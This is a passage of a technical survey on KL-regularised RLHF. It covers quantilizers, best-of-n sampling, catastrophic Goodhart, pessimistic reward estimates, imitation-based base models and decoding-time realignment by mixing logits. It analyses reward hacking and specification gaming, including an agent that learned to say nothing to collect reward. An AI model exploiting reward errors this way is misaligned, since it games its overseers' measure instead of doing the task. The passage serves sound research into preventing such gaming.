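One can instead fix the largest allowed factor directly. A q-quantilizer ranks the base model's responses by reward and samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the idea in *New paper* (2015). Its researcher Jessica Taylor had proposed it as a safer alternative to maximising a utility function. A maximiser told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because its objective doesn't penalise one.

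Carey (2019) explains in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that a quantilizer gives no response more than 1/q times its base probability. This limit holds for any reward, so an absurdly high score for one response has no more effect than a score that just reaches the top fraction q. If any harm that the reward ignores averages k under the base model, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. Among all policies that respect the 1/q limit, the quantilizer has the highest average reward, since it gives the best responses as much probability as the limit permits.

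Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives its distribution for the idealised case in which no two responses have the same reward and every response has negligible probability. If Q(y) is the fraction of the base model's responses that score below y, then best-of-n multiplies the base probability b(y) by n · Q(y)^(n−1), which is at most n.

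This is also a reward tilt, with log Q as the reward and λ = n − 1. Q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base model, so ψ(λ) = −log(1 + λ), and the KL curve gives

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

Several papers had treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no response has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so the formula is accurate for long texts and moderate n.

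The table compares the methods on the four responses. Here the quantilizer's top fifth consists of exactly C and D.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from b | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tilt, β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 5.9 |
| Reward tilt, β = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 13.0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.61 | 5.0 |
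| Best of 5 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.87 | 0.74 | 4.5 |

The quantilizer and the stronger tilt are almost equally far from b. The tilt has a higher average reward because no policy with the same divergence can exceed it. It gets there by making D 13 times as likely as under b, compared with 5 times for the quantilizer, so the quantilizer loses less if D's reward is an error.

Best-of-n is nearly optimal when only the ranking of responses matters. Gui and colleagues measured the win rate, which is how often the new policy's response beats one from the base model. Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1), within one percentage point of the highest possible at the same divergence.

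Best-of-n sampling strongly suppresses low-ranked responses, but this hardly affects the KL divergence in its usual direction, KL(π‖b). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n on the reverse divergence, KL(b‖π). At n = 100 this is about 94 nats, compared with 3.6 in the usual direction.

Gui and colleagues also question whether KL divergence measures what developers care about, because two policies with the same divergence can behave very differently. They found large differences in response length that the estimated KL did not reflect. Estimating the divergence from samples is hard, and a training method that optimises against the estimate can exploit its errors, whereas best-of-n does not need an estimate.

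Carey shows that a quantilizer's guarantee needs an upper limit on how much the reward underestimates a response. If the part of the outcome that the reward misses can be very good as well as very bad, the base model's rare successes may balance out its rare disasters, and the quantilizer might keep the disasters and drop the successes. If that part can be a large benefit but only a limited cost, imitating the base model or simply maximising the reward gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

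His experiments used three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. A car had to escape a valley but earned reward for moving to the right, a one-legged robot had to hop but earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball game gave points for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the true objective in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the robot task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the experiments support quantilizers as a protection against extreme optimisation more than they support the theory.

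The limit also applies only to the unit being ranked. If two successive choices are each drawn from their own top fraction q, the pair can become up to 1/q² times as likely as under the base model. Applying a quantilizer separately to each of hundreds of tokens would therefore guarantee very little about the whole response.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The limit exp((r_max − r_min)/β) is useless if rewards have no upper bound. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the measured reward U as the sum of true quality V and an error X, and ask whether a small KL divergence ensures that a high U comes with a high V. That depends on how often extreme values occur under the base model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), however small a is. Power laws such as t^(−3) are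 heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are light-tailed.

Their argument starts from the responses with a reward above some large t, which have total probability F(t) under the base model. Suppose that a new policy raises this total to c/t, where c is a constant, and scales the other responses down evenly. These responses have rewards above t, so they add at least about c to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

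(c/t) · log(1/F(t))

For a heavy-tailed reward, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c or more. Since c can be any number, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence.

With F(t) = t^(−3) and a gain of c = 10, the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.15 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats at a threshold of a million. At the higher threshold, the policy answers like the base model except once in every 100,000 responses, when it gives one with a reward above a million. With an exponential tail, F(t) = e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of nearly 10 nats at a threshold of 1,000, and raising the threshold does not reduce it.

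Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If V is light-tailed, its average must approach the base model's as the divergence vanishes, so such a policy has an enormous measured reward but almost no more true quality than the base model. When the rewards are heavy-tailed, the formula for the optimum also fails, because the normaliser Σ b(y) exp(r(y)/β) is infinite for every β and the penalised objective has no maximum.

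Light tails rule this out. The previous section showed that no policy's penalised reward exceeds β log Z, which rearranges to

E_π[r] ≤ ( KL(π‖b) + ψ(λ) ) / λ

for any λ at which ψ(λ) is finite. A limit on the divergence therefore limits the reward. If, in addition, X and V are independent and V has no upper bound, Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The proxy is imperfect, but optimising it hard still works.

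They find the same split for a policy that samples from the base model and keeps only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. This policy is a quantilizer whose q is the fraction of responses that pass. When the errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average quality of the surviving responses returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. So a quantilizer with a tiny q limits the harm from heavy-tailed errors but does not improve quality.

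To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal for the small model, and for Starling on the Llama texts. An outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous.

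Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, but Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by about 13.4 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

This is good evidence against heavy tails in these two models, though the search covered only a minute part of the possible sequences. It is not evidence that the KL penalty is sufficient. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising against a small reward model eventually lowers true quality, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In their counterexample, the error is large and random for responses of roughly average quality and zero for all others. High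 scores then come almost entirely from the average group, so selecting more strongly for high scores stops improving quality, even though quality and error both have light tails.

They also stress that low-divergence policies with enormous rewards are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training may well find others. Bounded rewards, such as automatic checks that award 0 or 1, prevent the problem altogether. But bounding the reward for an unbounded goal can do damage. Trading profits, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a capped reward gives an agent no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

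### Rewards that include their own uncertainty

Another approach is to lower the reward wherever it is uncertain. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) replace the single score for each response with a probability distribution over scores, then ask which single number the objective should use. Two natural choices have opposite effects.

In the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues, exp(r/β) is a likelihood, so when r is uncertain, we average exp(r/β) over its possible values. The effective reward is then β log E[exp(r/β)], which is at least as high as the mean score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty therefore raises a response's effective reward, which is the opposite of what one wants when optimization pushes the policy toward errors in the reward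 model.

The second answer imagines an adversary who chooses the score distribution to make the reward as low as possible, and who has to pay β for each nat of divergence from the original distribution. The adversary's best choice is another exponential tilt, this time towards low scores, and the effective reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

For normally distributed scores with mean μ and variance σ², this is μ − σ²/(2β). The optimal policy is then proportional to the base model times exp(μ/β) times exp(−σ²/(2β²)), where the third factor accounts for uncertainty. As β shrinks, the influence of uncertainty grows faster than that of the reward.

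Developers often train several reward models to estimate uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues show that three rules for combining the models' scores are special cases or approximations of the formula above. The effective reward approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. The third rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, is exact when the scores are normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 3 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 2.4, and at β = 1 the exact effective reward is 1.43, while the variance rule gives 1.6. At β = 0.25 the exact value is 0.40, but the variance rule gives −0.8, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

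The paper contains no experiments. It relies on earlier evidence that pessimism helps, including a 2024 finding by Coste and colleagues that cautious rules reduced reward hacking, meaning high scores without better responses. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions but noted that models in an ensemble can share the same errors. This seems to be the approach's main weakness, because when all the reward models overrate the same strange text, their disagreement is zero and so is the correction. Hahami and colleagues accept that the variance has to track real uncertainty, and they point out that reward models are usually trained on which of two responses won, which discards how close the comparison was. They also suggest using a low quantile of the scores when a response's score distribution is heavy-tailed, because estimates of the exponential average become unstable.

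Several cited methods from 2025 add caution in other ways. Xu and colleagues fine-tune the reward model to be pessimistic. Sun and colleagues train a reward model that outputs a distribution, and use the spread of that distribution to penalise the policy.

### Base models that imitate a trusted policy

All of these corrections change the reward and take the base model as given. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the base model is also a weak point. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the people the base model imitates. But the base model's training ensures at best that KL(people‖b) is small, and the penalty keeps KL(π‖b) small. Together these do not bound KL(π‖people), because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. If people never take some action and the base model takes it with probability 0.001, the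 first two divergences can both be below 0.002 while the third is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves. It starts by giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, adjusts the weights by how well each hypothesis has predicted so far, and then predicts with the weighted average.

1. Choose a simple event E that has never happened, and a policy that earns a nearly maximal reward.
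2. For every hypothesis, construct a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts the reward-seeking policy.
3. The twin's program is only Δ bits longer, where Δ covers descriptions of the event, the reward and a few fixed routines. Its weight at the outset is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
4. Until E happens the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
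5. Once E happens, the twins together hold a share of about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's prediction, and switching to the reward-seeking policy costs a KL divergence of the order of Δ bits.

That divergence does not depend on how long the agent acts, and more data for the imitator affects it only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A limit that is safe for an imitator with little data can therefore hardly be relaxed for one with far more.

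The imitator is a linear mixture of hypotheses, so it gives some probability to anything that one of its hypotheses makes likely, and the reward tilt can amplify that probability even when it is small.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in a real model. They had the open model Mixtral-8x7B write a conversation between a teacher and a student, and trained an agent to write the teacher's lines, with a reward based on how positive the student's replies were. They used a network design that kept the total divergence from Mixtral below 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode, rather than a fixed penalty, which in their trials had either stopped mattering once the agent found a high-reward strategy or prevented it from learning at all.

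With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half of the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. After that, the transcript showed two silent speakers, so Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence, with moderate success. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the teacher played by the unmodified model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

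A total divergence of 10 nats is enough to make an event with a base probability of 1 in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student, and infer that the agent is further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. Their judgment of plausibility is a guess about the training data, which may well contain many broken transcripts. The experiment shows more directly that the total divergence matters rather than the divergence per token. With the same total, empty replies were about as frequent in longer episodes as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20.

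The theorem and the experiment only partly support each other. The theorem is about an imitator that nobody can build, and describing a reward-seeking planner would probably take far more than the 29 bits that correspond to 20 nats. In the experiment, silence was a simple behaviour that happened to earn reward, but the theorem requires reward-seeking policies to be simple in general, which Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify. They also left out one of the four 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn much reward. Still, the experiment is a clear case in which a bounded reward and a strict limit on KL led to bad behaviour.

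Changing the type of penalty does not solve this. A limit on total variation distance, which sums the absolute differences in probability, does worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely, even if the base model perfectly copies the trusted people. In the four-response example, all the probability that moves goes to D. A KL limit at least gives no probability to responses the base model cannot produce. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the situations that policies reach instead of the actions they choose, but Kwa and colleagues note that the weakness they found in KL divergence remains when it is used for that comparison.

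Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but replacing the base model. The earlier *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. A single hypothesis can therefore veto an action, as a single member can in a geometric mixture. If the set of plausible hypotheses includes the truth, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the real demonstrator does, so any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator.

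These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help. It asks less often over time, in the sense that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. When Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper, no one knew how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and they were reluctant to recommend a small ensemble of models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also expect the imitator to be less capable, since a policy that avoids everything its demonstrators might never do cannot be much stranger or more inventive than the demonstrators are.

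## Changing the penalty after training by mixing two models' logits

A large β keeps the trained model close to its base model and a small β makes reward hacking more likely, so developers often train several models with different values and compare them. With large models, each extra run takes a lot of compute. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) shows that one trained model can be used to approximate the others. Its method, decoding-time realignment (DeRa), mixes the logits of the base model and the trained model during generation, and a single number λ sets the effective β.

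### From one β to another

Let a be the optimal policy for penalty β, so that a(y) = b(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Solving for the exponentiated reward gives

exp(r(y)/β) = Z · a(y)/b(y)

The optimum for another coefficient, β/λ, is proportional to b(y) exp(λ r(y)/β), which is b(y) times the left-hand side raised to the power λ. Therefore

π*_{β/λ}(y) ∝ b(y) · ( Z · a(y)/b(y) )^λ ∝ b(y)^(1−λ) · a(y)^λ

The factor Z^λ is the same for every response, so normalisation removes it. The reward has also dropped out, so we don't need to evaluate it again. In the previous section λ stood for 1/β, but here it multiplies the trained model's 1/β, so λ = 2 halves the penalty coefficient and λ = ½ doubles it.

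In the four-response example, the optimum at β = 1 is a = (0.15, 0.24, 0.32, 0.29). Rescaling a²/b to sum to 1 gives (0.02, 0.07, 0.26, 0.65), the optimum at β = 0.5.

Liu and colleagues extend the formula to several rewards. Suppose a developer has trained models a_1, …, a_K from the same base b at the same β, each a_i on its own reward r_i. The optimum for the weighted reward Σ λ_i r_i is then proportional to b^(1−Σλ_i) · a_1^λ_1 · … · a_K^λ_K, where the exponents still sum to 1.

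### The per-token rule

The formula applies to whole responses, and its normaliser is a sum over every possible text. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the same exponents to the next-token distributions, an approximation that the next section examines. If h_a and h_b are the two models' logits, the next token comes from

softmax( λ h_a + (1−λ) h_b )

Generation then works as follows:

1. Run both models on the prompt and the text so far to get h_a and h_b.
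2. Add the logits with weights λ and 1−λ, and apply the softmax.
3. Draw a token, append it, and repeat until the end-of-text token appears.

Running two models doubles decoding time and memory. Liu and colleagues therefore also recommend using the mixture to try many values of λ, then retraining only at the promising ones and deploying a single retrained model. Averaging the two models' weights instead of their logits would avoid the extra time and memory, but it performed worse.

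### Comparisons with retrained models

The simplest test rewarded only summary length. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small, a small text-to-text model, to summarise news articles, then trained it at β = 0.1 with a reward of 0 for summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 for all others. For each λ, they compared the mixture with a model retrained at β/λ. The two earned similar rewards, which rose with λ, and produced similar distributions of length. As the reward rose, PaLM 2, a large Google model used as a judge, preferred summaries from both to the base model's less often.

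The second test used Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human preferences between summaries. The base and reward models were both versions of T5-Large, and β was again 0.1. Liu and colleagues tried λ = 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to β from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2 compared pairs of summaries for 1,000 test posts, in random order to cancel any preference for the summary shown first. Some mixtures with λ above 1 beat the trained model, so the original penalty had been too strong, as retraining confirmed. The mixtures' win rates were generally close to those of the retrained models, even at λ above 1.

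The results were less favourable on a second measure, pairwise accuracy, which is how often a model gives the summary people preferred a higher average log-probability per token than the one they rejected. The mixtures and the retrained models scored about the same at small λ, but the gap between them widened as λ grew. Win rates may not reveal such a gap, because two models can beat the same opponent equally often with quite different summaries.

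Liu and colleagues also used the method to adjust Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained at β = 0.1 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They scored mixtures with λ from 0 to 2 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The score was near its peak at λ = 1 and almost as high at λ = 0.5, so they retrained the model at β = 0.2. The new model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it solved 30.0% of problems, against 12.7% for the original and 36.5% for the base model.

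In the last test, PaLM 2 had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. The reward came from a model trained to detect invented content. One list contained an argument for letting student loan debtors declare bankruptcy and one against. At λ = 0.011, which is nearly the base model, the rewritten text included a claim about low-income borrowers that was in neither argument. At λ = 2, the text restated only the two arguments, in ordinary prose. At λ = 5, the model copied them word for word, with stray characters in between. Liu and colleagues present this as an illustration and give no error rates.

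### Interpolation and extrapolation

When λ is between 0 and 1, the mixture's odds between any two tokens lie between the two models' odds. So if one token is much less likely than another under both models, it is also much less likely than that token under the mixture.

When λ is above 1, the mixture divides by a power of b, which can greatly boost a token that b almost never produces, as in the first section. Suppose training raises the probability of a sensible token from 0.5 to 0.9 and happens to raise that of a nonsensical one from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The nonsensical token is still rare under a, but its probability in the mixture is about 0.6% at λ = 2 and 99.9% at λ = 5. This may be why the rewriting example broke down between those two values, though Liu and colleagues didn't trace the cause.

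### What if the trained model is not the optimum?

The derivation is valid for any positive λ, but only if a is exactly optimal. Suppose that training missed the optimum, and let e(y) be the factor by which a(y) is too high or too low. The mixture is then proportional to

π*_{β/λ}(y) · e(y)^λ

Interpolation shrinks the error from training, and extrapolation magnifies it. If training made one response three times too likely relative to another, the mixture makes it 1.7 times too likely at λ = ½, 9 times at λ = 2 and about 59,000 times at λ = 10.

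The derivation therefore does not guarantee that the mixture will match retrained models above λ = 1, and their agreement there is an empirical finding. The mixture magnifies the errors in a and adds the error of mixing token by token, while the retrained model has training errors of its own.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, restate a result by Rafailov and colleagues that any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for the reward β log(a(y)/b(y)). The whole-response mixture is therefore always optimal for *some* reward, but this implicit reward covers everything that training changed, including unwanted side effects. For example, Zephyr's implicit reward includes its loss of mathematical ability, so raising λ also increases the weight on that loss.

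Extrapolation may work as often as it does because logits tend to move steadily in one direction during training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this for reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, extending the line between the logits at two checkpoints to predict the logits at a later one. On all four benchmarks, the extrapolated model scored higher than the model that was actually trained further, averaging 0.467 against 0.448. This supports using extrapolation to improve a model, but it also shows that the prediction was inexact, since an exact one would have matched continued training. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same formula during training to approximate the policy that further training would produce.

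### Distilling the mixture into one model

Zhu, Xie and colleagues avoid running two models at inference by training one model to imitate the mixture. Their base model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. The second model was DeepScaleR, which other researchers had trained from the base model with 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on mathematics. For each λ, Zhu and colleagues trained a copy of the base model for 200 steps to minimise its KL divergence from the mixture's next-token distribution.

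| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.0 | 19.6 | 80.2 | – |
| Distilled, λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 28.8 | 83.7 | 17 |
| DeepScaleR (λ = 1) | 37.5 | 30.4 | 85.2 | 34 |
| Distilled, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 85.2 | 37 |
| Distilled, λ = 2 | 37.5 | 28.3 | 85.0 | 42 |
| Distilled, λ = 5 | 31.3 | 27.5 | 84.0 | 48 |
| Distilled, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 25.0 | 81.6 | 51 |
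| λ = 2, repeated once | 29.2 | 25.0 | 81.4 | 55 |
| λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.6 | 15.4 | 75.9 | 60 |

AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. With eight attempts per problem, λ = 1.5 gets nine more correct answers out of 240 than DeepScaleR on AIME 2024, too few to rank the two. The token savings are much clearer. Zhu and colleagues describe the 55% saving as having no loss in performance, which is roughly true compared with the base model, but the model with this saving is less accurate than DeepScaleR on all three tests.

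In the last two rows, the distilled model replaces model a and the mixing and distillation are repeated. If each student copied its mixture exactly, repeating λ = 2 once would match λ = 4, and repeating it twice would match λ = 8. Both models' outputs were shorter and less accurate than those of the models distilled directly at λ = 5 and λ = 10, so the students are not exact copies. Two hundred steps may be too few to reach a mixture as far from the base model as λ = 10, or errors may accumulate with each repetition.

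### Building the control into a single model

Distillation fixes λ permanently, but Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, keep it adjustable with one extra layer. They copy the model's first layer, set the copy's output weights to zero so that it passes its input through unchanged, and insert it before the original layers. DPO then trains only this new layer. During generation, the text passes through the network both with and without the new layer, and the two sets of logits are mixed as in DeRa.

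For Qwen2.5-7B, training the layer took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours 35 minutes for the whole model. Only one set of weights has to be in memory, but the key-value cache takes twice the space and generation is slower.

| λ | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MT-Bench, turn 1 | MT-Bench, turn 2 | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2 | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8 | 57.3 |
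| 1 | 45.1 | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7 | 58.4 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 8.48 | 5.94 | 69.0 | 59.6 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5 | 61.1 |

These results are for Qwen2.5-7B. Arena-Hard consists of difficult user requests, and another language model judges the answers. As λ increases, scores for single answers and truthfulness rise, while scores for mathematics and the second turn of a conversation fall. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower second-turn scores to the preference data, which contained only single-turn exchanges. Another round of ordinary training on longer conversations reduced the drop. Using λ = 2 for the first answer and λ = 0.3 for the second also helped, raising the second-turn score from 5.58 to 7.71.

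Much of the damage seems to come from restricting the training to one layer, not just from the data. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* also reports DPO on the full network with the same preference data, and that model scored 7.80 on the second turn. Mixing it with the base model at λ = 2, as in the original DeRa, raised the score to 8.28 and the Arena-Hard win rate to 58.0%. Extrapolating with two full models can also hurt performance, however. On Arena-Hard it beat DPO alone for three of the four base models, but for the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the win rate fell from 15.6% to 9.9%.

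The same design can adjust how long a model reasons. Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained the extra layer of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on short solutions, so that λ = 0 gives long reasoning and λ = 1 gives short reasoning. A negative λ puts a negative exponent on the short-reasoning version, which pushes the model towards even longer reasoning. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose by nearly 4% over the original model.

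### Diffusion models

Diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step they draw the next image from a normal distribution whose mean a neural network predicts. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applies the exponents 1−λ and λ to the two models' distributions at each step. The result is again normal, as with the two bell curves in the first section, so the method needs no sum over outcomes. With equal variances, the new mean is (1−λ)μ_b + λμ_a.

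Their theorem covers only λ between 0 and 1, because a negative weight could make the precision negative. But in their setup the noise schedule gives both models the same variance, so the precision is the same at every λ. So the loss of image quality they observe at large λ must have another cause, probably that the mean has moved too far.

Manujith and colleagues trained SDXL, an open image model, at six values of β from 500 to 10,000 and used each resulting model to approximate the others. They scored the images for 500 prompts with three automatic measures. For λ up to 1, the average error was below 0.5% of the mean score on each measure, but this overstates the precision of the approximation because the scores hardly vary between models. On PickScore, a model of human preferences, the models retrained at β = 1,000 and above all scored between 0.2308 and 0.2314.

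Extrapolation was less accurate. Starting from the model trained at β = 2,000, the mixture for β = 1,000 scored 0.2296, while the retrained model scored 0.2314, as high as the starting model. For β = 500, the retrained model's score dropped by 0.0040 and the mixture's by 0.0070. A developer relying on the mixture would have concluded that quality begins to fall at a higher β than it does.

Each training run took about 336 GPU-hours, so replacing a sweep of five values with one run saves about 1,340 GPU-hours. But generating each image then requires predictions from both models at every step.

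Interpolation can also partly repair a model trained with too small a penalty. Manujith and colleagues took three models that showed reward hacking, with exaggerated colour and contrast, and mixed each with the base model to approximate β = 2,000. They compared the resulting images with those of a model trained at that value, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower means more similar. The distance fell from 73.0 to 50.7 for the model trained at β = 250 and from 61.6 to 47.1 at β = 500, but only from 50.0 to 48.4 at β = 750.

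## Mixing whole responses versus mixing one token at a time

Decoding-time realignment starts from a formula for complete responses, but it mixes the two models' next-token distributions and renormalises at every token. This generally gives a different distribution from mixing whole responses, because it chooses each token by the probabilities the models give it at that step, regardless of whether they agree about what comes after it.

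### The missing factor

Let c be the response so far and v a candidate for the next token. Under the whole-response mixture, the probability of v is proportional to the total weight of all complete responses that begin with c and v:

Σ_r Π_i p_i(c v r)^w_i

where r runs over every possible continuation. By the chain rule, p_i(c v r) equals p_i(c) · p_i(v | c) · p_i(r | c v). The first factor is the same for every v, so it cancels in the normalisation. The second does not depend on r and comes out of the sum. This leaves

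P(v | c) ∝ [ Π_i p_i(v | c)^w_i ] · F(c, v), where F(c, v) = Σ_r Π_i p_i(r | c v)^w_i

A token-by-token mixture computes the term in brackets. The extra factor F is the normaliser of a second mixture, over all possible continuations of v. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) call F the continuation normaliser in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*. Computing it exactly is infeasible for long texts, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length.

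If the exponents are non-negative and sum to 1, F lies between 0 and 1. By the identity from the first section, −log F is the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences that any single distribution over continuations can have to the models' distributions. F is therefore 1 when the models have the same distribution over continuations after v, and it falls as their distributions diverge.

Suppose two models each give the first tokens *a* and *b* probability 0.5. After *a*, one model gives the two possible second tokens probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives them (0.1, 0.9). After *b*, both models give (0.5, 0.5). With exponents ½ and ½, the token-by-token mixture gives *a* probability 0.5. In the whole-response mixture, F is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 after *a* and 1 after *b*. The first tokens therefore have weights 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so *a* has probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) =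 0.375.

A negative exponent reverses the effect. With exponents of −1 on the first model and 2 on the second, F after a is 0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1, or about 8.1. The whole-response mixture then chooses a as its first token 89% of the time, compared with half the time for the token-by-token mixture. For any extrapolation between two models, F is at least 1 and grows with the difference between them. Whole-response extrapolation therefore moves towards tokens that lead to disagreement, whereas whole-response interpolation moves away from them. In this example, the KL divergence from the first model is 1.1 nats for token-by-token extrapolation and 2.4 for whole-response extrapolation. Realignment with λ above 1 can thus be milder than the retrained optimum it is meant to approximate.

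### Correcting the samples

The standard corrections avoid computing F by using numbers that the decoder produces anyway. Let q be the token-by-token mixture and z_t its normaliser at step t. If ρ(y) is the product of all the z_t along a response, the whole-response mixture is

p(y) = q(y) · ρ(y) / Z

So ρ measures, up to a constant, how much q over- or under-samples each response. In the example with exponents ½ and ½, ρ is 0.6 for responses that start with a and 1 for those that start with b.

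Importance resampling uses ρ in two steps:

1. Draw M complete responses from q and record ρ for each.
2. Return one of them, chosen with probability proportional to ρ.

Metropolis–Hastings is an older and more general method, which starts from one sample, proposes a change, and accepts or rejects it according to a ratio of probabilities. The change can be as small as a new ending. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, proposed a version for language models that draws a completely new response each time:

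1. Draw a response from q and make it the current one.
2. Draw another. If its ρ is higher, it replaces the current response. If not, it does so with probability ρ(new)/ρ(current).
3. Repeat until M responses have been drawn, and return the current one.

Both methods cost M full generations with every model. The generations can run in parallel, and the selection afterwards takes almost no time. In the example, the probability of starting with a approaches the target of 0.375 at different speeds:

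| Responses drawn | Importance resampling | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.416 | 0.380 |
| 4 | 0.406 | 0.376 |

Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, prove that this ordering holds for every M when the exponents are non-negative and sum to 1. The output of Metropolis–Hastings is then at least as close to the whole-response mixture as that of importance resampling, measured by total variation or by KL in either direction.

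If δ measures how far apart the models are, the KL divergence of the token-by-token mixture from the target shrinks like δ⁴ as the models approach one another, so halving the difference between them divides the error by about 16. With Metropolis–Hastings and two draws, the error shrinks like δ⁸, so the same halving divides it by about 256. Importance resampling keeps the δ⁴ rate but divides the constant by M². Interpolating token by token between models that a strong KL penalty has kept close together should therefore do little harm.

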